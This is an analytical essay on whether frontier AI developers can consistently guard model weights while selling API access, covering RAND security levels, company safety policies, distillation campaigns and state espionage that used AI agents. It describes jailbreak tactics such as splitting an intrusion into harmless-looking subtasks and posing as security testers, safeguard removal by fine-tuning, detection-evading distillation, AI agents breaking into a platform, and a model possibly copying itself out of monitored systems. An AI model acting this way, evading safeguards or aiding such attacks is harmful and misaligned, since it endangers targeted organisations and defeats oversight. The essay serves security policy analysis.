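# Public access to dangerous-capability AI models as part of the security perimeter

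## Two kinds of protection: guarding the weights and controlling who may use the model

Companies that build the most capable AI models keep the models' weights secret and sell the public access to the models' answers. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. Customers use an API (application programming interface) to send requests to a model on the developer's computers and get replies without receiving the weights.

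Keeping a model's weights secret while openly selling access to it causes few problems when the model can do little harm. It causes more once the model can give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because a government or criminal group that wants this help may be able to buy access instead of stealing the weights. A security perimeter is the boundary across which an organisation controls what goes in and out. The weights clearly belong inside it, but it is much less settled whether customers' access does too.

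### Using a model without possessing it

RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, judged the weights to be the part of an AI system most worth guarding, because they hold the results of nearly everything expensive about building it: the data, the computing power and the accumulated refinements in training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, and to run the stolen weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to generate text. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights themselves may reveal it. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

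*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, at a cost of $200,000 or more. That would stop most hobbyists, but not a well-funded gang, let alone a state.

Unlike a paying customer, someone who steals a model's weights can use the model outside the developer's control. The thief may be able to remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model or built around it, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as the reason for guarding weights. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a malicious user can also run a model on private hardware and produce harmful material unmonitored.

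An API customer has none of this freedom, because every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can run a safeguard classifier (a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous), keep logs, close the account or withdraw the model. But if the model finds a flaw in a bank's software and the classifier lets the answer through, the flaw is as useful to the customer as to someone who had the weights. Some customers also look for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to give answers its safeguards should block, and a good one lets more of those answers through.

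The idea that an API is itself a safety control goes back to a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, who called it "structured access". Shevlane pointed out that a model is a tool people can use without having a copy of it, whereas much of the earlier debate had treated models as information that a developer could publish or withhold. A developer could keep the model on its own machines and let outsiders interact with it on set terms, to spread safe uses while preventing dangerous ones. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model.

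In Shevlane's scheme, guarding the weights and controlling use depend on each other. Restrictions on the API are pointless if someone steals the weights, and a thief has much less reason to steal the weights if those restrictions are weak.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight theft borrows its vocabulary from the same 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and security staff at AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and set a security level against each class:

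- **Security Level 1 (SL1)** should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who fire off mass attacks at no particular target.
- **Security Level 2 (SL2)** should stop professional hackers who are looking for an easy opportunity and will spend only modest effort on any one victim.
- **Security Level 3 (SL3)** should stop organised cybercrime groups and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee with access to the systems.
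- **Security Level 4 (SL4)** should stop the routine operations of the leading state hacking organisations.
- **Security Level 5 (SL5)** should stop the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND designed the scale for theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. It called misuse of legitimate APIs an important problem but left it out of scope. That was a reasonable way to keep the study manageable, but it means a company could in principle satisfy SL5 while selling the full abilities of the same model to any paying customer, and the sale would not count as a weakness on the scale.

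Selling access to a model does make its weights harder to protect in one way, though. Commercial models have to be available online around the clock, usually through an API, and RAND noted that this limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

### What the companies' own policies require

Each of the leading developers publishes a policy based on dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for example in hacking or biology, at which the developer commits to stronger protection. The thresholds usually depend on uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what other available tools would give. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer takes on two sets of duties, one for securing the weights and one for deploying the model safely.

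The day-to-day work of these two kinds of protection overlaps very little. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic listed deployment measures such as classifiers that read requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Under security, it listed hardware keys, decoy files of fake weights to expose intruders, sweeps of its offices for listening devices, and a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights.

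Google DeepMind separates the two kinds of protection most sharply. Version 3.1 of its framework, in force since April 2026, sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and large-scale manipulation. Once a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind requires adequate security for the weights, even if the model never leaves the company. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. Before an outside release, staff must build and test the safeguards, write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and get approval from an internal governance body. For internal use, Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to address the risk of misuse by employees.

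For models that can speed up or automate AI research, Google DeepMind also requires deployment safeguards before high-risk internal use, because such models could do damage from inside the company.

Google DeepMind allows itself to count weaker security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It may also treat the existence of a comparable public model with few safeguards as a point in favour of a release.

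OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, which the company still linked to in September 2026, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to the forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology and chemistry always requires security controls, but misuse safeguards only if the model is deployed externally, which is close to how Google DeepMind divides the two. According to the same analysis, OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at Critical.

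In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By 7 August, the company had decided that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response: a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, the strictest isolation for any work involving Astra, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools inside the company. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures protect against the model escaping or misbehaving. Stopping a spy from stealing the weights is a different problem, although some of the same measures help with both.

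On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly, with strengthened protections against harmful cyber use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Under OpenAI's rules, then, the top rating means more safeguards but does not rule out public release.

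OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and in late September it was still writing down the new rules for training. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place. The May 2025 version set out a "Deployment Standard" and a "Security Standard" under separate headings. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological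 weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the work people entrust to them, and one concerns automated research, but none is specifically for hacking.

Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing protections, called ASL-3, for a model that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls on the weights. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model to the public, it must publish an analysis of the risks. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis.

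### Whom each duty is meant to stop

The two sets of duties developed in response to different adversaries. Weight security is designed to stop thieves, and at the top of RAND's scale the thief is a foreign intelligence service. Most deployment safeguards are designed for a customer with bad intentions and moderate skill, one of very many, whom a classifier or a closed account can stop.

Company policies follow this pattern only loosely, and most of them aim for security well below the top of the scale. For hacking, Google DeepMind recommends level "2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It concedes that states might want such a model, but argues that automated cyber-defence could reduce the effect of a theft, so the benefits of higher security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. For biological and similar weapons,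 it argues instead that the groups that would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. For deployment, Google DeepMind asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given how often the model refuses, how well it resists jailbreaks and how widely it will be available. It does not name a class of attacker that deployment protections must withstand.

Anthropic is a partial exception, because its recommendations for the industry cover the same attackers for both routes. For help with known weapons, developers should show that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and small teams much more dangerous. For novel weapons, the standard extends to well-resourced groups, with security at roughly SL4, and for automated research it covers users "backed by top-tier states". This is the most consistent treatment in the three policies,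 but Anthropic does not promise to carry it out alone. Its own plan for novel weapons is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

In May 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and judged that this was more likely to result from customers using a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, than from theft of the weights.

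If that is right for some dangers, a developer that spends heavily on keeping a state from getting the weights has to explain why the same state can open an account, perhaps under a false name, and use the model. There might be a good explanation, since an account gives the state less than the weights would, and the developer can monitor the account and close it. But how much less depends on the capability and on how well the safeguards hold.

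Developers and governments have four main ways of controlling that access. A developer can offer everyone a version with the most dangerous abilities blocked or removed, which is the approach behind Anthropic's 2026 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It can reserve fuller access for people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. A government can decide who may use the model, by law or by direct control. Or the developer can keep the model for its own staff and systems, in the strictest form on an isolated network of the kind that the SL5 Standard of 2026 describes.

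## Is it inconsistent to seal the weights and sell the answers?

In October 2023 OpenAI presented the sale of access as one of its ways of protecting the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a statement in which the company explained that outsiders got its most capable models through an API so that the weights and source code stayed under control. If the aim is to keep a valuable file inside the company, the two policies fit together well. They fit less well when the developer guards the file because of the harm an attacker could do with the model. The charge of inconsistency then runs as follows:

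1. The dangerous thing about a model is its capability, for example the ability to find flaws in software. The file that stores the capability is harmless in itself.
2. The API delivers the capability to customers.
3. A hostile state can become a customer, through intermediaries if necessary.
4. Therefore sealing the weights leaves the danger in place.

The charge of inconsistency holds only if an account gives an adversary roughly what the weights would. Otherwise, sealing the weights removes some of the danger, and the dispute is over how much.

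### Testing the premises

The claim that the danger lies in the capability is mostly right, since a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it. To use a model on the scale of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, someone needs the weights, a harness (the software that lets the model use tools) and enough computing power, according to Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. An account includes the computing power. That matters in China, where American export controls have made advanced chips scarce. Chinese developers who collect training material from American models do so on American computers and keep their own free for other work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

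But developers also have reasons to guard weights that have nothing to do with misuse. One is that a thief avoids the cost of training. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, added in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the thief doesn't need a world-class team or months of research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a theft could wipe out years of a country's technological lead and make an arms race worse. A company that guards its weights for these reasons can sell answers without contradicting itself. The charge of inconsistency applies only to the claim that secrecy protects the public from misuse.

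An API gives customers only the capability the developer chooses to release, plus whatever they can get past the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards with little work. *AI Security Priorities* cites research in which fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on a small number of examples removed them and left the model's abilities intact. The thief has to do this only once, while a customer who relies on a jailbreak has to find one, keep it working after the developer notices, and start again when the developer changes the model.

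How much this difference matters depends on the subject. A request to find flaws in a widely used program looks much the same whether the customer wants to repair the program or attack the people who run it. If the developer wants to serve the repairers, some of the answers it permits will also be useful to attackers. Fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a biological weapon, so a developer can block those requests while refusing fewer legitimate customers.

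A hostile state can almost certainly get an account. CNAS describes "transfer stations", businesses that resell unauthorised access to American models through proxy servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore. They advertise on ordinary Chinese shopping sites, where the leading reseller of access to Anthropic's Claude has more than 50,000 transactions. One operator lists banned accounts among its regular business expenses. American developers have traced large copying campaigns to Chinese firms that used networks of fraudulent accounts.

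These resellers can hide who is asking and from where, and can mix suspicious requests with other customers' ordinary ones, but they cannot hide the requests themselves, because the model has to process them. An intelligence service that uses an account to plan an attack therefore has to send the details to an American company, which is a deterrent for some operations.

But it is less of a deterrent than it sounds. The company may see a request and be unable to connect it to a wider campaign. Customers can also reach some models through a cloud provider instead of the developer. Amazon, for instance, promises its cloud customers that it will not share their requests and answers with the companies whose models it hosts, and CNAS notes that in such cases the developer may see little or nothing.

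### Five things an adversary might want

"Capability" covers several things, and different adversaries want different ones. A criminal gang may need only a few useful answers. A rival developer wants millions of answers to train its own model, while a military planner may care most about having a model that nobody else can monitor or switch off during a crisis.

| What the adversary wants | What an ordinary account gives | What the weights give |
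|---|---|---|
| Answers to permitted requests | Yes, with the provider's computing power included | Yes, if the thief has the computing power |
| Answers to blocked requests | Sometimes, for as long as a jailbreak works | Yes, once the thief has removed the safeguards |
| Training data for a rival model | Yes, until the provider notices and closes the account | Yes, as much as the thief's computers can generate |
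| Unmonitored and modifiable use | No: requests pass through the provider's systems, and the provider decides what customers may change | Yes |
| Use that the provider cannot withdraw | No, although customers keep the answers they already have | Yes |

Only someone with the weights can use the model unmonitored, modify it, and keep using it without the provider being able to cut them off. For answers the provider permits, an account may be more useful than stolen weights, because the user needs no chips and usually gets access to the developer's next model, while a stolen copy gradually goes out of date.

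Selling a model's answers can expose some of what sealing its weights protects, because another developer can train a model on those answers to give it some of the same abilities. This is called distillation, and CNAS describes four ways of doing it. A developer can have the stronger model write training examples, clean up existing data, or score the weaker model's attempts, or can extract its step-by-step reasoning. Many American companies hide their models' reasoning to guard against distillation, although carefully written requests can sometimes still extract it.

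The result is a separate model that the adversary owns and can modify and run in private. So an account can eventually provide weaker versions of the goods in the last two rows. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillation can reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures.

It is hard to say how much weaker the copy will be. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model. It speeds up or replaces some stages of a training process that still needs other data, algorithms, hardware and skilled people, and its contribution to Chinese AI is unclear from the public evidence. CNAS thinks the contribution is large, but concedes that measuring it directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled material, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.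 Its main argument is that competitive firms would not invest so much in distillation if it did not benefit them. This is reasonable evidence of a commercial benefit, but much weaker evidence that distillation transfers the particular abilities that make a model dangerous.

### The case that weight security adds little

Alec Muffett's *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* puts the opposing view most bluntly. Muffett grants that RAND's recommendations are sound practice for a company's internal documents but thinks they are useless for frontier models. Muffett compares the models to Unix, AT&T's operating system. Universities needed its source code for research, and AT&T supplied it under strict legal conditions, but people largely ignored the conditions and passed copies around. By about 1995 Linux, a free replacement, had made the secrecy irrelevant.

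The analogy is imperfect because AT&T had to give the code to the universities that needed it, whereas API customers never receive the weights. The arrangement Muffett describes also lasted around twenty years before Linux ended it. Even a fraction of that time would be very useful to a developer trying to keep a hacking tool scarce while others repair their software.

A stronger version uses the idea of marginal risk, which the NTIA, a US government agency, defined for open-weight models as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models and other technologies. Applied to theft, this means that weight security is worth only the difference between what a thief could do with the weights and what they could do without them. That difference might be small if the thief could instead use answers from an account, a model distilled from those answers, or the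 next good open-weight model.

CNAS notes that American companies have spent heavily on keeping intruders and disloyal employees away from their weights, but distillation gets around these defences because it doesn't require access to the weights. The blogger dshr (2026) argues that distillation will be very hard to stop. A distiller can spread requests over millions of internet addresses, tens of thousands of accounts and every closed model that has the desired ability, so each company sees only a fraction of them. As open-weight models improve, dshr adds, their developers need fewer answers from closed models to catch up.

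The complaint also has a legal form. LawAI explains in a commentary on the law of distillation that trade secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers, so it is hard to argue that a distiller has taken a secret.

None of this shows that weight security is worthless, and CNAS does not suggest it is. Its recommendations concern detecting and deterring distillation, and Toner warned that too narrow a focus on distillation could draw attention away from break-ins and insider theft. Weight theft and distillation need separate work, so a company can defend well against one and badly against the other. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which proposes a way to catch weights being smuggled out in a model's output, notes that distillation requires "an entirely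 different set of defenses".

### Brundage's reply and Banerjee's motives

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* shortly after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. In it he responded to the objection that there is little point in protecting the weights if someone can distil the model. He thought people sometimes overstated the effect of distillation. He had not seen proof that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on answers from OpenAI's o1, but even if it did, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests. He also expected that distillation would sometimes not be enough and an attacker would still want the weights, for instance when the base model matters a lot.

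He also argued that some weights will always merit strong protection, because they cost billions of dollars, contain sensitive data or perform sensitive tasks. That is a reason to develop the technology even if many models do not need it.

The evidence from R1 has aged. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote, in a post that dshr quotes, that by July 2026 leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, where they had previously been six to ten months behind. But a model that is the first to find some class of software flaw may be most dangerous during those few months. Brundage's point about especially sensitive weights does not depend on the gap.

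Brundage also argues that a model in constant use can be secure, because almost nobody who uses it needs direct access to its weights, and the weights of a large model take up terabytes. A developer could therefore keep the weights in something like a deep vault and let "good" traffic pass through well-understood channels, with limits on how much data can leave. This protects the weights but gives the developer no way to decide which answers are good traffic. The charge of inconsistency depends on that question, which Brundage leaves out by setting misuse aside at the start of the essay.

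If accounts were nearly as useful as weights, there would be little reason to steal the weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee lists possible motives and is sceptical about several. He doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since a country like Russia lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. The weights also wouldn't reveal much beyond the architecture about how to build the next model, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal research. A state might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee is unsure it would be worth the money if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

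Banerjee takes more seriously the motives for theft that an account would serve badly or not at all. An attacker could remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. A lagging country could steal a model that its developer uses internally and has not released. Banerjee's example is a future model that makes AI research five times faster, which would help the thief's own researchers catch up or overtake. Activists might want to publish the weights on principle. He thinks states would avoid publishing them, because the developer could recognise its own model, for instance by having trained it to respond to a secret phrase. Banerjee also counts the model itself as a possible thief, since it might copy itself to computers its developer does not monitor.

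The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to an unreleased model, because the developer isn't selling its answers. A developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use and sells a weaker one has good reason to guard the stronger model's weights more closely.

We can conclude very little from the record of actual thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one earlier leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta and Mistral. Known thefts may be rare because theft is hard, or because attackers have so far been able to get enough through accounts. Some thefts may also have stayed secret. RAND's security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

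### An example with invented probabilities

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there are two routes to a catastrophe over some period: misuse through the API, with probability *a*, and theft of the weights, with probability *t*. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*).

If the API is fairly well protected, with *a* at 15%, and the chance of theft is 20%, the total risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. An expensive security programme that cuts the chance of theft to 2% lowers the total to 1 − 0.85 × 0.98, or about 17%, removing nearly half of the risk.

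If the API is poorly protected and *a* is 60%, the same programme lowers the total only from 68% to about 61%.

The improvement equals the fall in *t* multiplied by (1 − *a*), the chance that the API route fails. Weight security therefore loses value steadily as misuse through the API becomes more likely, and it becomes worthless only when that misuse is certain. Likewise, better control of the API is worth more when the weights are safe. This is the arithmetic behind Shevlane's view that the two protections depend on each other. It also suggests spending the next dollar on API control in the leaky case, where cutting *a* from 60% to 15% and leaving theft alone would take the total from 68% to 32%, a far larger drop than the weight-security programme achieves.

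The calculation treats every catastrophe as equally bad, but a theft could be much worse than misuse of an account, because the thief can run the model at any volume, for any purpose, for years. Suppose misuse through an account does 1 unit of damage and theft does 10, and the damage adds up if both happen. With the leaky API, expected damage is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.6 units before the security programme and 0.6 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.8 afterwards. The programme cuts expected damage by more than two-thirds, even though it lowers the chance that something goes wrong by only about 7 percentage points.

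This is probably the best argument for guarding weights behind an imperfect API, but it fails when a single answer is enough to cause the harm. If someone uses an API account to get working instructions for a pathogen, keeping the weights secret does not protect the victims.

The assumption that the two routes are independent is also doubtful. One state may be able to use both, and a determined and competent state is more likely to succeed at each. In the extreme case, the less likely route succeeds only when the more likely one does, so the total probability is the larger of the two. If the API route has a 60% chance of success, the total is then 60% both before and after the security programme. If it has a 15% chance, the programme lowers the total from 20% to 15%, a third of the reduction calculated by assuming independence.

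Attackers also respond to defences. If better weight security leads would-be thieves to work harder on jailbreaks, and *a* rises from 15% to 25%, the total after the programme is about 27% instead of 17%. Conversely, tightening the API can make theft more attractive, so a developer that restricts public access should expect more attempts on its weights.

Customers might also be able to steal the weights by using a model's hacking ability against the company that hosts it. Banerjee finds it very unlikely that weak attackers could do this, unless AI gives attackers a large advantage over defenders. The possibility has looked less remote since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If customers can steal weights this way, poor control of the API raises *t* as well as *a*, and improving weight security without fixing the API will reduce risk less than planned.

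### When the two policies are consistent

To be consistent, a developer must name the harm and the adversary, then check both theft of the weights and misuse of the public model against them. It need not spend equally on both. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry show that this approach can justify quite different measures. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, where the adversaries are individuals and small teams, Anthropic recommends restrictions on use that are hard to get past reliably, but only precautions against opportunistic theft. A small team is much more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal its weights.

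It is consistent for a developer to guard its weights against a capable state while selling access if the harm depends mainly on things an account does not provide, such as private use on a large scale or a model that nobody can switch off. It is also consistent if the developer's safeguards work against that state, even when the state buys access through resellers to hide its identity and can keep going after losing thousands of accounts. Testing the safeguards only against amateurs does not show that they would stop a state. The developer has to check these conditions again for each capability, because a classifier that reliably blocks questions about pathogens may do little to stop requests to find bugs.

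Sealing the weights while selling the answers is inconsistent when the answers on sale, or those an easy jailbreak can unlock, are enough to do the harm the developer cites as its reason for guarding the weights. Hacking comes closest to this. A working method of attack remains useful after the provider closes the account that obtained it, at least until somebody repairs the flaw, and customers who want such methods for defence make the same requests as attackers. The developer can still have good commercial reasons for keeping the weights secret, but it can't claim that secrecy keeps the capability from a hostile state unless it also controls who gets the answers.

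## What adversaries have obtained through ordinary accounts

An adversary can gain a model's capability in three ways without obtaining its weights. The adversary can use the model in an attack, collect its answers in bulk to train a rival model, or use individually harmless answers to bring out a dangerous ability in an open-weight model. Spies, criminals and companies have already done the first two, but the evidence for the third comes from an experiment.

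Most of what the public knows about the real cases comes from the companies that run the models. These companies see only their own traffic, can report only what they detect, and have a commercial interest in drawing attention to copying by Chinese rivals.

### The espionage operation of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the roughly 30 targets. The group got into "a handful" of them.

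The operators built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The framework kept track of the whole attack, which the copies could not see. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Most of their hacking tools were standard and open-source.

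Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting a foothold in the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second.

This is an estimate of how much labour the model did, which is different from uplift. A well-resourced state group could presumably have carried out some of these intrusions without Claude, using more people and more time. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

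The deception about security testing worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic does not say how long the operation had been running by then. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. But the group appeared to have already handed its access to some victims' networks to other teams, and banning Claude accounts could not revoke that access.

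### What the 2026 threat reports add

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Most targets were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and the operators were especially interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

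The operators had AI agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to detect a tool, because the attackers had to write a new one. Defenders gain much less time if the rebuilding is automatic.

Criminals used Claude in similar ways. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One group broke into a software provider and stole the data of roughly 200 of its customers. Another attacker stole a victim's API key (the password a customer's software uses to reach the model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have stopped this, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer.

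Other cases involved less experienced people, such as a group of Chinese undergraduates who, according to CyberScoop, ran what amounted to a workshop for exploits. Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication now reveals little about who is behind it. In June 2026, it had already found that the most dangerous users were distinguished by how they organised the model's work and no longer by technical skill. That finding came from a study of 832 accounts it had banned over the previous year for hacking-related misuse. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic caught all of these accounts, so they may not be typical of the ones it missed.

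States also use accounts for research. Chinese military researchers had Claude write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have served either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not take this as evidence of an imminent biological threat. Its classifiers worked well on the subjects they were built to restrict, but they could not distinguish good intentions from bad in research on new compounds that might become drugs or poisons.

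Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or attackers may have found the older models good enough.

### The distillation campaigns

Rival developers want far more answers from a model than hackers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The September report named more companies and gave much larger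 numbers.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
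| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ too much to establish a reliable trend. The figures also don't show how much training data each company got. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as the work of its own Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

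When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, Alibaba moved to another pool. A company can also collect other people's conversations with Claude instead of using its own accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts of such conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to record the conversations that passed through it.

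American developers other than Anthropic have reported similar activity. OpenAI accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Google identified a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English, and said its systems recognised it in real time. Google traced the extraction attempts it blocked in 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, not to state hacking groups, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

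In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based AI companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*).

In the clearest case of a company pursuing a dangerous capability, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking ability of Anthropic's Fable before releasing its own GLM 5.3 model. Anthropic's safeguards made the results poor, and Zhipu's staff eventually gave up on Fable. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Zhipu could therefore still collect material on hacking, despite the safeguards on Fable. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is not open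 to the general public.

### Why the traffic looks like normal custom

Developers often distil their own models, for instance to make smaller and cheaper versions, and may permit others to do so. The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation adversarial when someone does it covertly or against the developer's terms, and notes that every common method also has harmless uses. A student may ask a model to explain its reasoning step by step, and a software company may ask it to criticise a draft or grade another model's answers. An adversary can make the same requests in identical words.

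Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt isn't suspicious on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are a sign of distillation.

Spreading the requests across many accounts makes this pattern harder to see. The 16 million exchanges in the February report average fewer than 700 per account. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. That is a lot for a person typing questions, but normal for a business whose software calls the model automatically. One network of resellers controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can learn much from the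 volume.

Blocking distillers' methods can also affect honest customers. Anthropic has restricted developers' ability to edit the earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's hidden reasoning. Distillers had used such edits to get at the reasoning, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers also have legitimate uses for them. It had already strengthened its classifiers against distillation when it launched Fable 5. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may still have to pay for a request blocked by mistake, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

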